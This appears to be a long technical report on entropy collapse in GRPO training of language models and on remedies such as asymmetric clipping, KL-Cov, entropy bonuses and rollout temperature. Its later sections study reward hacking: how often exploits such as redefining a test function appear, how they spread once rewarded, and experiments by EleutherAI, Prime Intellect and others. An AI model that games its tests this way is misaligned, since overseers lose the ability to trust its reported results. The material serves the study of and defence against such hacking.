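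Even the sign of the correlation between entropy and accuracy can vary. For the mathematics model that Jin and colleagues trained, the correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, +0.05 on AIME 2025 and +0.63 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. For a Llama model, it was −0.83 on IF-Eval.

The law has a more basic limit when applied to reward hacking. Cui and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers partly to avoid hacking, so their results don't cover runs in which the proxy reward and the true reward diverge. A model can lose entropy by concentrating probability on either a correct method or an exploit.

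### What speeds up the fall

Jin and colleagues identify three influences on how fast entropy falls: the clipping limits, the number of updates per batch of rollouts, and the diversity of the training problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem at a temperature of 1.0. The table gives the entropy at the end of training and two averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The run at four updates per batch is the best baseline for the clipping and token-selection runs.

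| Training setup | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Upper clipping limit raised from 1.2 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Lower clipping limit reduced from 0.8 to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
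| Lower clipping limit raised from 0.8 to 0.88 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
| Only tokens with zero or positive advantage | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Only tokens with zero or negative advantage | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

**Clipping.** With the usual upper limit of 1.2, clipping never stops GRPO from reinforcing a token with a probability of 0.9, because that probability can grow by at most 11%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. The upper limit therefore holds back mainly rare tokens, whose reinforcement would have raised entropy. Xu and colleagues estimated the effect of each clipped token and also found that most tokens clipped at the upper limit would have raised entropy, while most clipped at the lower limit would have reduced it. Asymmetric clipping, one of the standard remedies for collapse, relies on this difference.

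**Updates per batch.** The trainer can split a batch of rollouts into parts and update the weights after each one. From the second update onward, the rollouts come from a slightly older policy, so training is no longer strictly on-policy. Going from one update to four cut the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. With the higher upper limit, where entropy was already rising, more updates made it rise faster. Extra updates seem to speed up whatever change in entropy is already under way. Four updates also change the weights four times as often for the same number of rollouts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of older data.

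Entropy can collapse even when training is strictly on-policy. Xu and colleagues compared one update per batch, which is on-policy, with eight. In both cases entropy dropped sharply from about 0.25 within 50 steps and soon approached zero. Their listed learning rate for on-policy methods is almost three times the off-policy rate, which may explain why using a single update did so little to prevent collapse.

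**Diversity of the training problems.** Final entropy was 0.118 with the full set of problems, 0.029 with a random selection of 616, and 0.024 with 616 from a few clusters of similar problems. Clustering made less difference than the number of problems, and at one of the five sizes tested the clustered set ended with higher entropy than the random one. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the small clustered set than with the full set (45.1% compared with 44.1%), but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts was lower (69.6% compared with 74.4%). If a study trains on a few hundred similar tasks, as a small study of one exploit might, entropy is likely to fall fast, and average accuracy may not reveal it.

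In the last two rows of the table, training only on tokens with zero or positive advantage left almost no entropy, whereas training only on tokens with negative advantage raised it to 0.884. Jin and colleagues conclude that positive-advantage tokens are the main cause of collapse. This fits the covariance formula, since the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, and a positive advantage makes them more likely. But positive advantages lower entropy only on average. Rewarding token C in the example raises entropy, even though its advantage is positive.

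Accuracy varies little across the table, but the comparison favours the collapsed models because Jin and colleagues tested every model at a temperature of 1.0. At that setting, a model with very low entropy answers almost as it would under greedy decoding, while one with an entropy of 0.5 makes many more random choices.

Collapse also makes a model's confidence less informative, so a high probability is weak evidence that a collapsed model's answer is right. Before GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave its correct answers higher probabilities per token than its incorrect ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap. A negative entropy bonus, which speeds up collapse, made this overconfidence worse, and a positive bonus reduced it.

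### How collapse stops learning

Low entropy stops learning in GRPO by making the rewards in a group uniform. If the model passes a problem with probability p, the expected variance of the rewards in a group of g independent rollouts is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

With eight rollouts, this is 0.22 when p is 0.5 and only 0.017 when p is 0.02. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) describes a stall of this kind in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The policy lost most of its entropy by about step 175. It then kept to a few solution paths, new samples added little information, and learning stagnated.

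A model can already be close to this state when reinforcement learning begins. Developers often start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate worked solutions, and then apply reinforcement learning to the checkpoint with the best test score. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested this practice on programming problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 problems, saved checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data, and trained each with GRPO for 400 steps, using eight rollouts per problem. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

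More fine-tuning raised the pass rate before reinforcement learning from 15.1% to 18.7%, while entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120. During GRPO, the order reversed. The least fine-tuned checkpoint peaked at 80.6% of test problems solved at least once in ten attempts, while the most fine-tuned one peaked at only 48.1%.

Aphale and Liu explain the failure with a threshold. With eight rollouts per group, more than half of all groups have identical rewards once the pass rate falls below 8.3%. In one seed, the most fine-tuned model had a pass rate of just 2% by step 200, which implies that about 85% of groups provided no learning signal. Doubling the number of rollouts to 16 roughly halves the threshold to 4.2%, so groups of that size would not have prevented the failure. By symmetry, most groups of eight also have identical rewards when the pass rate is above 91.7%, including when the passes are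 hacks.

They ran the same procedure on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B for contrast. Its checkpoints started with pass rates of 35% to 41%, and all improved slightly.

The results support checking entropy before training, but they don't establish the whole causal chain. Groups with identical rewards can stop a model from improving, but they don't explain why its pass rate fell from 18.7% to 2%. The threshold applies to each problem separately, whereas Aphale and Liu applied it to an average over test problems. The gap between checkpoints also depends heavily on how it is measured. When evaluated with 128 attempts per problem instead of 20, the least fine-tuned checkpoint solved 59.7% of problems within ten attempts after GRPO, and the most fine-tuned one solved 55.3%. Every Qwen checkpoint did worse on this measure than it had before GRPO, including those that started with more entropy.

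*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, which covers hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, also reports that a good SFT score can be misleading. In some cases, reinforcement learning from a better-scoring SFT model gave much worse results than starting from the base model. Loss on held-out reasoning examples and the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts were better predictors of performance after reinforcement learning.

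Raising entropy does not always help. Aphale and Liu retrained their most fine-tuned checkpoint with label smoothing, which teaches a model to give every token in the vocabulary a little probability. Its entropy rose, but its peak score during GRPO was only 21.4%, compared with 52.7% for the same seed without smoothing. Smoothing had added probability to tokens whether or not they could lead to a correct solution.

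### What to log

The main curve should show policy entropy at T = 1. Runs at any other rollout temperature also need a curve for temperature-adjusted entropy. Runs with different rollout temperatures can be compared by having each checkpoint answer the same set of prompts at T = 1. Jin and colleagues used 1,000 randomly chosen training prompts to measure their model's entropy before training.

The average should cover every token the model generated and exclude the prompt and any padding. Jin and colleagues found that entropy on the prompt itself had almost no correlation with accuracy (about 0.07) across three mathematics benchmarks. The two common ways to average can give very different numbers. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, and another has 900 tokens with an average of 0.1. Averaging within each response first, as Cui and colleagues do, gives 0.30,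 while pooling all 1,000 tokens gives 0.14. Either is acceptable if the experiment's report specifies which one it uses, but a change in response lengths can shift the pooled average even if the average entropy of each response stays the same.

Published entropy thresholds should also be read with care. Aphale and Liu suggest treating a starting checkpoint as high-risk if its entropy is below 0.18 nats, and stopping a run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. But they measure entropy only at the first generated token, and during training they take the lowest value among five test problems, so their 0.18 can't be compared with an average over whole responses. They also chose the cutoff using the same Qwen checkpoints they applied it to, and it flags the one that scored highest in their more thorough evaluation.

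It helps to log entropy separately for passing and failing rollouts. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found that failing rollouts keep higher entropy, so the overall average can fall just because more rollouts pass. If failures average 0.4 and passes 0.2, raising the pass rate from 20% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.36 to 0.24, even though the average within each group stays the same. Researchers studying reward hacking should also split the passing rollouts into honest solutions and hacks wherever a true reward makes that possible.

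Several other measures make the curve easier to interpret:

- The shares of all-passing and all-failing groups show whether low entropy has begun to remove the learning signal.
- The share of problems solved at least once in many attempts can fall while average accuracy rises, as it did when Jin and colleagues increased the number of updates.
- A count of distinct word sequences across responses gives a cheap check on variety. In the same experiments, it had a correlation of about 0.88 with entropy. It can't tell a new method from a new wording, so a sample of solutions still needs reading.
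- The true reward or hacking rate, measured on the same rollouts, shows what the model is becoming certain of.

For a more detailed diagnostic, Xu and colleagues estimate the entropy change from a sampled token with probability p and advantage A as −ηA(1 − p)²(ln p + H). Logging the positive and negative contributions separately shows whether entropy is steady because little is changing or because large increases and decreases cancel. The estimate relies on the same simplifying assumptions as the covariance formula, so it should only supplement the measured entropy.

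Entropy needs frequent logging in the first few hundred steps, when most of the fall usually happens. A logarithmic axis helps later, because a drop from 0.05 to 0.005 is almost invisible on a linear one.

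## Choosing a way to keep entropy from collapsing

When entropy is heading towards zero, experimenters commonly change the clipping limits, limit updates from the few tokens that lower entropy most, add an entropy bonus to the loss, or raise the rollout temperature. They can soon see from the entropy curve whether a control has raised entropy. It is harder to tell whether the control has improved the trained model, and most of the measured gains are small.

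### Asymmetric clipping

Asymmetric clipping sets separate limits on how far repeated updates on one batch can raise or lower a token's probability. Let r be the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time, and let A be its advantage. The token contributes to the objective

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A)

where the clip function replaces any r outside the given range with the nearest limit. Both ε values are normally 0.2, which gives the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2. If A is positive, the contribution stops growing once r passes 1.2, and the token gets no further push. If A is negative, the push stops once r falls below 0.8.

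At the first update on a new batch, r is 1 for every token, so clipping does nothing. A run with only one update per batch therefore gains nothing from different clipping limits, although its entropy can still collapse. (Asynchronous systems, which replace the weights while rollouts are still in progress, are an exception.)

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced asymmetric clipping after its ordinary GRPO runs quickly lost entropy and produced nearly identical responses within some groups. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, so *DAPO* raised ε_high from 0.2 to 0.28 to let the probability of unlikely tokens rise further. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 on one batch instead of 0.012. If it reached its limit on every batch, it would need 10 batches instead of 13 to reach a probability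 of 0.1. *DAPO* left ε_low at 0.2 because raising it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens towards zero.

Raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy higher but contributed little to the final score. *DAPO* added its techniques to GRPO one at a time while training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The higher limit raised the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%, which is less than one extra problem on a 30-problem exam. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing groups of responses that all received the same reward with new groups.

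In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) split the entropy change from one update into parts due to rewards and to each clipping limit. They found that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' measurements. Loosening the upper limit or tightening the lower one can therefore raise entropy.

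To isolate the effect of clipping, Park and colleagues considered random rewards unrelated to the response. The reward's contribution then averages to zero, but the two clipping effects remain. In their account, ordinary clipping pushes the policy towards lower entropy even when there is nothing to learn, so falling entropy alone is not evidence of learning. The directions of the two effects depend on a few tokens holding most of the probability, which is typical of pretrained language models. The proofs also use a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every token in every context.

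Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, saw entropy move in the same two directions in real training runs. With the lower limit tightened to 0.9, entropy rose throughout training, whereas at 0.8 or below it fell rapidly to near zero. With a high upper limit, entropy fell at first, then rebounded and kept growing. Tightening the lower limit did much less in the runs by Jin and colleagues, so the size of the effect varies between setups.

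Entropy can be sensitive to small interventions. Hao and colleagues doubled the weight of some unlikely tokens with positive advantages, which is roughly what raising the upper limit does for them. Doubling the weight of 10% of such tokens raised entropy noticeably, and at 20% entropy became so high that they left the run out of their comparison.

It is therefore better to treat 0.28 as a starting point than as a constant. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, describes adjusting ε_high between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy stable. Mistral used 0.3 for a smaller model that had first learned from worked solutions and began with much lower entropy.

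### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Clipping acts on any token that moves too far, whatever its effect on entropy. Cui and colleagues, who derived the covariance formula for entropy change, used it to pick out the tokens that lower entropy most. For each sampled token with probability p and advantage A, they compute

c = (ln p − average ln p) × (A − average A)

where both averages run over the tokens in the batch. Suppose the average ln p is −0.5, the average advantage is zero, and two of eight rollouts pass, so that advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. A token with a probability of 0.95 in a passing rollout has c = +0.78. A token with a probability of 0.05 in a failing rollout has c = +1.45, because making an unlikely token rarer also concentrates the distribution. The same unlikely token in a passing rollout has c = −4.3. Its update should raise entropy, so neither method interferes with it.

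Clip-Cov randomly selects a few tokens whose c falls in a chosen high range and removes their gradients. KL-Cov ranks all tokens by c and applies a KL penalty to those at the top, which keeps their probabilities close to what they were at sampling time. Hao and colleagues selected only two tokens in 10,000. Unlike Clip-Cov, KL-Cov needs more than one update per batch, as clipping does, because a KL penalty has no gradient while the current policy still equals the one that produced the samples.

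verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running both methods, gives results for two model sizes. When entropy in the GRPO run had levelled off, it was still more than ten times higher with KL-Cov. The table below shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks there and in two later comparisons. The benchmarks differ, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

| Experiment | Model | GRPO | Higher upper limit | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
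|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| verl | Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35.8 | – | 35.5 | – |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 44.7 | 45.7 | 44.4 |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 42.9 | – | 41.2 | – |
| *Not All Entropy Is Equal* | Qwen2.5-3B | 24.4 | – | 27.8 | 23.4 |
| *Not All Entropy Is Equal* | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | – | 28.6 (before failure) | 35.7 |

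The first two rows, from the methods' own developers, look encouraging, especially at 32 billion parameters. KL-Cov raised that model's AIME 2024 score from 21.8% to 36.8% and its AIME 2025 score from 16.2% to 30.8%. But raising the upper limit alone, a simpler method, achieved most of the AIME 2024 gain, reaching 35.6%. At 7 billion parameters, the order of the two covariance methods means little, because the published averages are not simple means of the seven benchmark scores, and a simple mean would put Clip-Cov ahead, 41.7% to 41.1%.

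The later comparisons are much less favourable. Clip-Cov beat GRPO in two of five, and KL-Cov clearly beat it in one of three. In that one win, shown in the last row, KL-Cov solved only nine more competition problems than GRPO, out of 100 across three exams, and it scored about three points lower on the 500-problem MATH-500 benchmark. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* also used a single training seed, so its differences could easily come from chance.

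Its 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run later fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on MATH-500 within 400 steps, as responses grew to the maximum length and stopped including a final answer in the required format. In most updates around that time, rewards did not differ within groups and Clip-Cov selected no tokens. Clip-Cov can remove harmful updates, but it can't pull a model out of a state in which nearly every rollout fails.

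The selection rule may also be imprecise. Hao and colleagues compared the covariance-based estimate with measured entropy changes at individual tokens and found correlations between about 0 and 0.05. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reported a good fit between checkpoints, but it used the whole vocabulary at each position and compared averages, so both findings can be right. Hao and colleagues' own estimate reached correlations of about 0.4. Their method, STEER, uses this estimate to reduce each token's weight according to the size of its predicted entropy change, down to a minimum of 0.7. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment in the table, STEER averaged 48.6%, the highest of any method they tested. Like the first results for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, this result still needs independent testing.

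### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus is hard to tune because the right coefficient depends on how strongly the rewards reduce entropy, which varies between datasets and during training.

*Magistral* reports that, in a 3-billion-parameter model, entropy fell on mathematics problems alone despite an entropy bonus, but exploded on a mixture of mathematics and code with the same coefficient. Raising the upper clipping limit worked better in both cases, maintaining entropy on mathematics and letting it decrease on the mixture. Mistral did not adopt the bonus. Telling the model in the prompt to be "as casual and as long as you want" also increased its entropy.

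An entropy bonus is especially risky on hard problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems that it almost never solved, even with many long attempts. When they added an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, entropy exploded early in training and never recovered, and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary training. This probably happened because almost every group of attempts contained only failures, which left little reward signal to oppose the bonus.

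Raising the upper clipping limit also increased entropy in this experiment, but it did not make more problems solvable. Qu and colleagues suggest that a single update on a rare success is too small to teach the model the whole solution but large enough to make it less confident in its usual tokens, so its output becomes more random without the model learning a new method. Putting the opening of a human-written solution in some of the prompts worked better, because the model could then find correct continuations to learn from. When the starting model has almost no chance of succeeding, this kind of guidance helps more than making its tokens more random.

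One remedy for the coefficient problem is to adjust the coefficient during training, as Skywork-OR1's adaptive control does. A fixed coefficient can be acceptable on a familiar dataset, but its benefit is doubtful. Hao and colleagues tried three values between 0.0001 and 0.01, and the best averaged 44.5%, compared with 44.2% for GRPO without a bonus. They also tested methods that give larger advantages to high-entropy tokens. These methods can backfire because they amplify any rise or fall in entropy already under way at those tokens. Once entropy started to fall, it fell faster than in ordinary GRPO.

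The strength of an entropy bonus also depends on where it enters the calculation. An ordinary bonus is added to the loss, so GRPO doesn't divide it by the standard deviation of the rewards. As a group's rewards become more uniform, the standard deviation shrinks and the division magnifies the remaining differences. The bonus stays the same size, so it becomes weaker relative to those differences just as the policy is collapsing.

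Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, measured how much this matters for a bonus on rare answers. They studied self-consistency training, which needs no answer key because it rewards each response for agreeing with the majority of its group. This reward drives the model towards a single answer, so to counter it they gave each response a bonus of −ln(share of the group with the same answer), multiplied by a coefficient.

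Suppose seven of eight responses agree. Each of the seven earns a reward of 1 and a bonus of 0.13 times the coefficient. The eighth earns no reward and a bonus of 2.08 times the coefficient. If the bonus is added before GRPO's division, the eighth scores higher than the others once the coefficient exceeds 1/ln 7, or 0.51. If the bonus is added afterwards, the eighth has a normalised advantage of −2.65 before the bonus, and the coefficient must exceed 1.55.

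Hwang and Hwang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 mathematics problems with a coefficient of 0.6. When they applied the bonus before the division, at most 2% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps, in all six training seeds. When they applied it after the division, 62% to 77% had collapsed, about as many as without a bonus. Whether the same coefficient prevents collapse can therefore depend on this order, so a description of the method should include it.

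### Raising the temperature

In the Skywork-OR1 experiments, a rollout temperature of 1.0 worked better than 0.6, and NVIDIA found that a high temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it. Hao and colleagues also consider temperature an unreliable remedy, but they base this on an earlier project, DeepScaleR. Their own runs all used a temperature of 1.0, so those runs add no independent evidence.

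Hwang and Hwang provide a mathematical argument for the same conclusion. Their model covers a single problem with a fixed set of possible answers, each with its own logit. Training follows the average gradient over all possible samples, and the loss uses the same temperature T as the sampler. Let z be the logits, so that z/T determines the distribution the sampler draws from. The gradient with respect to z contains a factor of 1/T because the objective depends on z only through z/T. Converting the resulting change in z into a change in z/T adds another factor of 1/T:

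rate of change of z/T = (1/T²) × (the rate that training at T = 1 would give from the same distribution)

At a temperature of 2, the sampled distribution therefore follows the same path four times more slowly than at a temperature of 1. With the Adam optimizer, which largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient, it is only two times slower. With a natural policy gradient, which corrects for how strongly each logit affects the distribution, there is no slowdown. Temperature doesn't change which answer is most likely at the start, and self-consistency training in this model preserves the order of the answers, so it converges on the same answer at any temperature.

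They also simulated 64 combinations of temperature, optimizer, reward and starting policy, some with different temperatures for the loss and the sampler. In 62 of the 64, the policy collapsed onto the same answer. In one example with a rollout temperature of 1, the policy, measured at T = 1, took 950 steps to give its leading answer a probability above 99.9%. It took 300 steps at a rollout temperature of 1.2 and 100 steps at 2.

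These counts seem to contradict the claim that a high temperature delays collapse, probably because they describe the policy at T = 1, not the distribution the sampler draws from. When training at T = 1 is close to collapse, nearly all samples agree and the updates become very small. A hotter sampler still draws minority answers, and penalties on them keep pushing the logits apart. If the sampler at T = 2 gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, the same logits at T = 1 give 98.8% and 1.2%. Temperature-adjusted entropy can therefore still look adequate in a high-temperature run when policy entropy is close to zero.

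The proposition does not really conflict with the benefit seen in Skywork-OR1, where He et al. rewarded correct answers, kept entropy above a floor in both runs, and compared accuracy after a limited amount of training. Hwang and Hwang instead studied where training ends up when the reward is agreement. Slowing the collapse can still be useful if the model learns something in the meantime.

Because the mathematical model uses average gradients, it also leaves out one of the main reasons to raise the temperature. In the model, even a very rare answer always contributes a little to the update, but in real training it contributes only if the sampler draws it. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 2% at T = 1 and a single wrong answer has the other 98%. A group of 16 rollouts then contains the correct answer 28% of the time. At T = 0.6, the correct answer's probability falls to 0.15%,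 and only about 2% of groups contain it. Temperature can therefore determine whether the language model discovers a rewarded answer at all, even if it can't prevent collapse afterwards.

### Whether higher entropy improves results

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* tested six training objectives at two model sizes and found that those with higher entropy did not consistently reach higher accuracy, contrary to the assumption behind these controls that a policy with more entropy will learn more. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy but ended with one of the lowest entropies. GTPO, a variant of GRPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. Under greedy decoding, it still solved 61.0% of MATH-500 problems at the smaller size and 71.0% at the larger, slightly less than GRPO's 63.8% and 71.8%.

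GTPO did worse than GRPO when the models had 64 attempts per problem. It solved 85.6% and 89.6% of the problems at least once at the two model sizes, while GRPO solved 93.0% at both. GTPO also kept the least variety in its correct solutions of any method. The study grouped these solutions by mathematical strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which is lower when a few strategies dominate. GTPO retained 84% to 86% of the untrained model's number. Methods that retained more strategies tended to solve more problems in 64 attempts, but the study compared only five or six methods at each size.

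The bonus for rare answers shows the same trade-off more directly. Without it, self-consistency training gave a single-attempt accuracy of 48.1%, and the model solved 56.1% of problems at least once in 32 attempts. With the bonus, single-attempt accuracy was 36.5%, but the model solved 71.0% of problems at least once in 32 attempts. Which model is better depends on whether users can check several answers and keep the right one.

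Too much entropy can also hurt performance. Hao and colleagues changed the clipping limits one at a time and measured average accuracy on mathematics. With upper limits of 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, accuracy was 44.0%, 44.2%, 43.7% and 42.3%. With lower limits of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, it was 43.7%, 44.2%, 42.5% and 42.0%. They conclude that entropy collapse and explosion are both harmful and that a stable level in between works best. But the ordinary limits of 0.8 and 1.2 gave the highest accuracy in both series, and entropy collapsed in that run too. The results are therefore stronger evidence for avoiding extreme limits than for any particular level of entropy.

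The results are even harder to interpret because the researchers tested each run at the checkpoint with the best AIME 2024 score, which can hide damage from later in training. This may be why an entropy bonus averaged 46.0% in a test with almost no clipping, ahead of GRPO's 44.9%, even though the bonus drove entropy up rapidly. With Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization, a method for holding entropy at a chosen level, performance first improved and then declined as entropy rose.

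Entropy can rise because the text is getting worse. When *DAPO* averaged the loss within each response before averaging across responses, each token in a long response counted for less. Training then penalised long stretches of gibberish and repetition too weakly, and both entropy and response length grew. Giving every token equal weight corrected this. An experimenter who sees entropy rise should therefore read some rollouts before treating it as useful exploration.

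For a run with several updates per batch, moderately raising the upper clipping limit is the sensible first choice because the limit is easy to set and needs no extra compute. With only one update per batch, an adaptive entropy bonus is a better candidate. Neither is likely to help when most groups fail completely. In that case, it makes more sense to choose easier problems or give the model hints.

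## Judging how exploration affects the discovery of exploits

Entropy controls aim to keep a model trying different behaviors, some of which may be exploits. GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after a rollout containing it has earned a reward. How long that takes depends on how likely the exploit is, how many rollouts each training step generates, and the rollout temperature. A rough calculation shows when temperature could have a large effect and when it has almost none.

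### How long an exploit takes to appear

If an exploit has probability p in each rollout, n independent rollouts contain it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

and the first appearance takes 1/p rollouts on average. Suppose the exploit depends on one decisive token, such as the first word of a line that redefines the tests. At T = 1 the model gives this token a probability of 0.0001 and gives the rest to a single alternative. Sampling at temperature T changes the token's probability to about 0.0001^(1/T). The table assumes 1,024 rollouts per training step, for instance 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each.

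| Rollout temperature | Probability per rollout | Average wait in rollouts | Average wait in steps | Chance of appearing within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00002% | 4.6 million | 4,500 | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 | 64% |
| 1.2 | 0.046% | 2,200 | 2 | 99% |

In a run of a few hundred steps, this exploit would probably never appear at a temperature of 0.6 and would almost certainly appear at 1.0 or 1.2. The wait differs by only about eight steps between 1.0 and 1.2.

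The figure of 4,500 steps assumes a single strong alternative. Temperature rescales a token's odds against each competitor separately, so if ten equally likely tokens shared the remaining probability, the wait at a temperature of 0.6 would be about 1,000 steps.

### What the calculation leaves out

Few exploits depend on a single word. Suppose the model must make four unusual choices, each with a probability of 10% against one alternative. The exploit again has a probability of 0.0001 at T = 1. At T = 0.6, the probability of each choice drops to 2.5%, and the average wait is about 2,500 training steps. At T = 1.2, it rises to 13.8%, and the average wait is under three training steps.

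These waits are similar to those for the single token, but top-p sampling affects the two exploits differently. With a threshold of 0.95, the sampler would discard the single rare token at all three temperatures, so the single-token exploit could never appear. The four-choice exploit can appear at T = 1, where the likelier token has only 90% of the probability at each choice. At T = 0.6 the likelier token has 97.5%, so the sampler discards the other one and the exploit can't appear.

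**Incoherence at high temperatures.** An exploit must be working code. If sampling at T = 1.2 added an average of one fatal error per 1,000 tokens, the gain over T = 1 for a 1,000-token rollout would shrink from 4.6-fold to 1.7-fold. A 100-token rollout would avoid a fatal error 90% of the time, so a high temperature could favour a short exploit over a long honest solution.

**Changes in p during training.** As entropy falls, the probability p of an exploit that has not yet appeared may also fall. Suppose p starts at 0.0001 and halves every 10 steps. Even in an endless run, the exploit would then appear only about 1.5 times on average, and 22% of runs would never find it. p can also rise before the exploit earns any reward, if training reinforces something related to it.

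### Measuring the starting probability

One way to estimate p is to sample from the starting model on the training prompts, with the temperature and top-p threshold planned for training, and count the exploits. This works for common exploits but can't rule out rare ones. If 10,000 samples contain no exploit, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A run of 200 steps with 1,024 rollouts each generates 204,800 rollouts, so at that limit it could contain about 60 exploits. Lowering the limit to one expected exploit per run would take about 614,000 samples without an exploit, three times as many as the run itself generates.

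Importance sampling takes less compute. The experimenter gives the model openings that tend to lead to exploits, then weights each resulting exploit by how likely the model was to write that opening itself. *Reward hacking indicators*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, tested this on coding problems with many kinds of loophole. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of about three in a billion, while direct sampling found about three in 10,000, roughly 100,000 times as many.

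One reason for the error is that many early exploits looked accidental. EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At one early checkpoint, 35 of the 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no such words, compared with about 32 of 192 at a later checkpoint. The openings all steered the model towards deliberate exploits, so they missed the most common early route to an exploit.

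These models learned from examples of exploits through supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may produce a different pattern. Still, the result is a reason to look for accidental exploits as well as rollouts in which the model plans to cheat, because a higher temperature produces more mistakes, and a few of them may happen to pass a faulty test.

### What happens after the first success

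Suppose one exploit appears in a group of 16 rollouts and the other 15 fail. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the exploit gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If k of G rollouts pass and all passes earn the same reward, each pass has an advantage of

√((G − k) / k)

If seven honest solutions had also passed, the exploit's advantage would be only +1.00, about a quarter as much. A larger reward for passing wouldn't change these advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

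One success usually changes the model only slightly. If an exploit has a small probability p of appearing in each sample, a group of 16 samples contains it with a probability of about 16p, so the average increase in its logit is proportional to p. The average increase is about 100 times larger for an exploit with a probability of 1% than for one at 0.01%. Each success makes later successes more likely, so the hacking rate stays flat for a long time and then rises suddenly.

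Entropy at the token that decides whether the model uses the exploit is as low when the model almost always chooses the exploit as when it almost never does, so only the hacking rate distinguishes the two states. With two options, entropy is 0.001 nats when the exploit has a probability of 0.0001, peaks at 0.69 when the options are equally likely, and returns to 0.001 when the exploit's probability reaches 0.9999.

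Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a small test of how the starting frequency affects this growth. The company trained a model with one billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each training step used 128 samples.

| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps until half the stories used it |
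|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words generally took longer, but even "Tuesday" was spreading quickly by the end. The lowest frequencies are very uncertain, because all six frequencies are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the three rarest words had appeared only once, twice and three times. Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe. The experiment supports this for words that appear at least occasionally in a few hundred samples, but it provides little evidence about an exploit with a probability of one in a million.

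A rewarded exploit doesn't always spread. Khalifa and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, but a 7-billion-parameter model first needed fine-tuning on examples that included hacks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks, and suggests that they may not generalize hacking from one problem to another. The report's dataset had about 750 problems and 26 types of exploit. If the types were evenly distributed, an exploit that worked on one problem would have worked on only about 28 others.

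### A loophole that took 80 steps to spread

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) built an environment in which the model Qwen3-4B solves programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution. Every problem has the same single loophole. If the model writes its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one. The prompt doesn't mention this.

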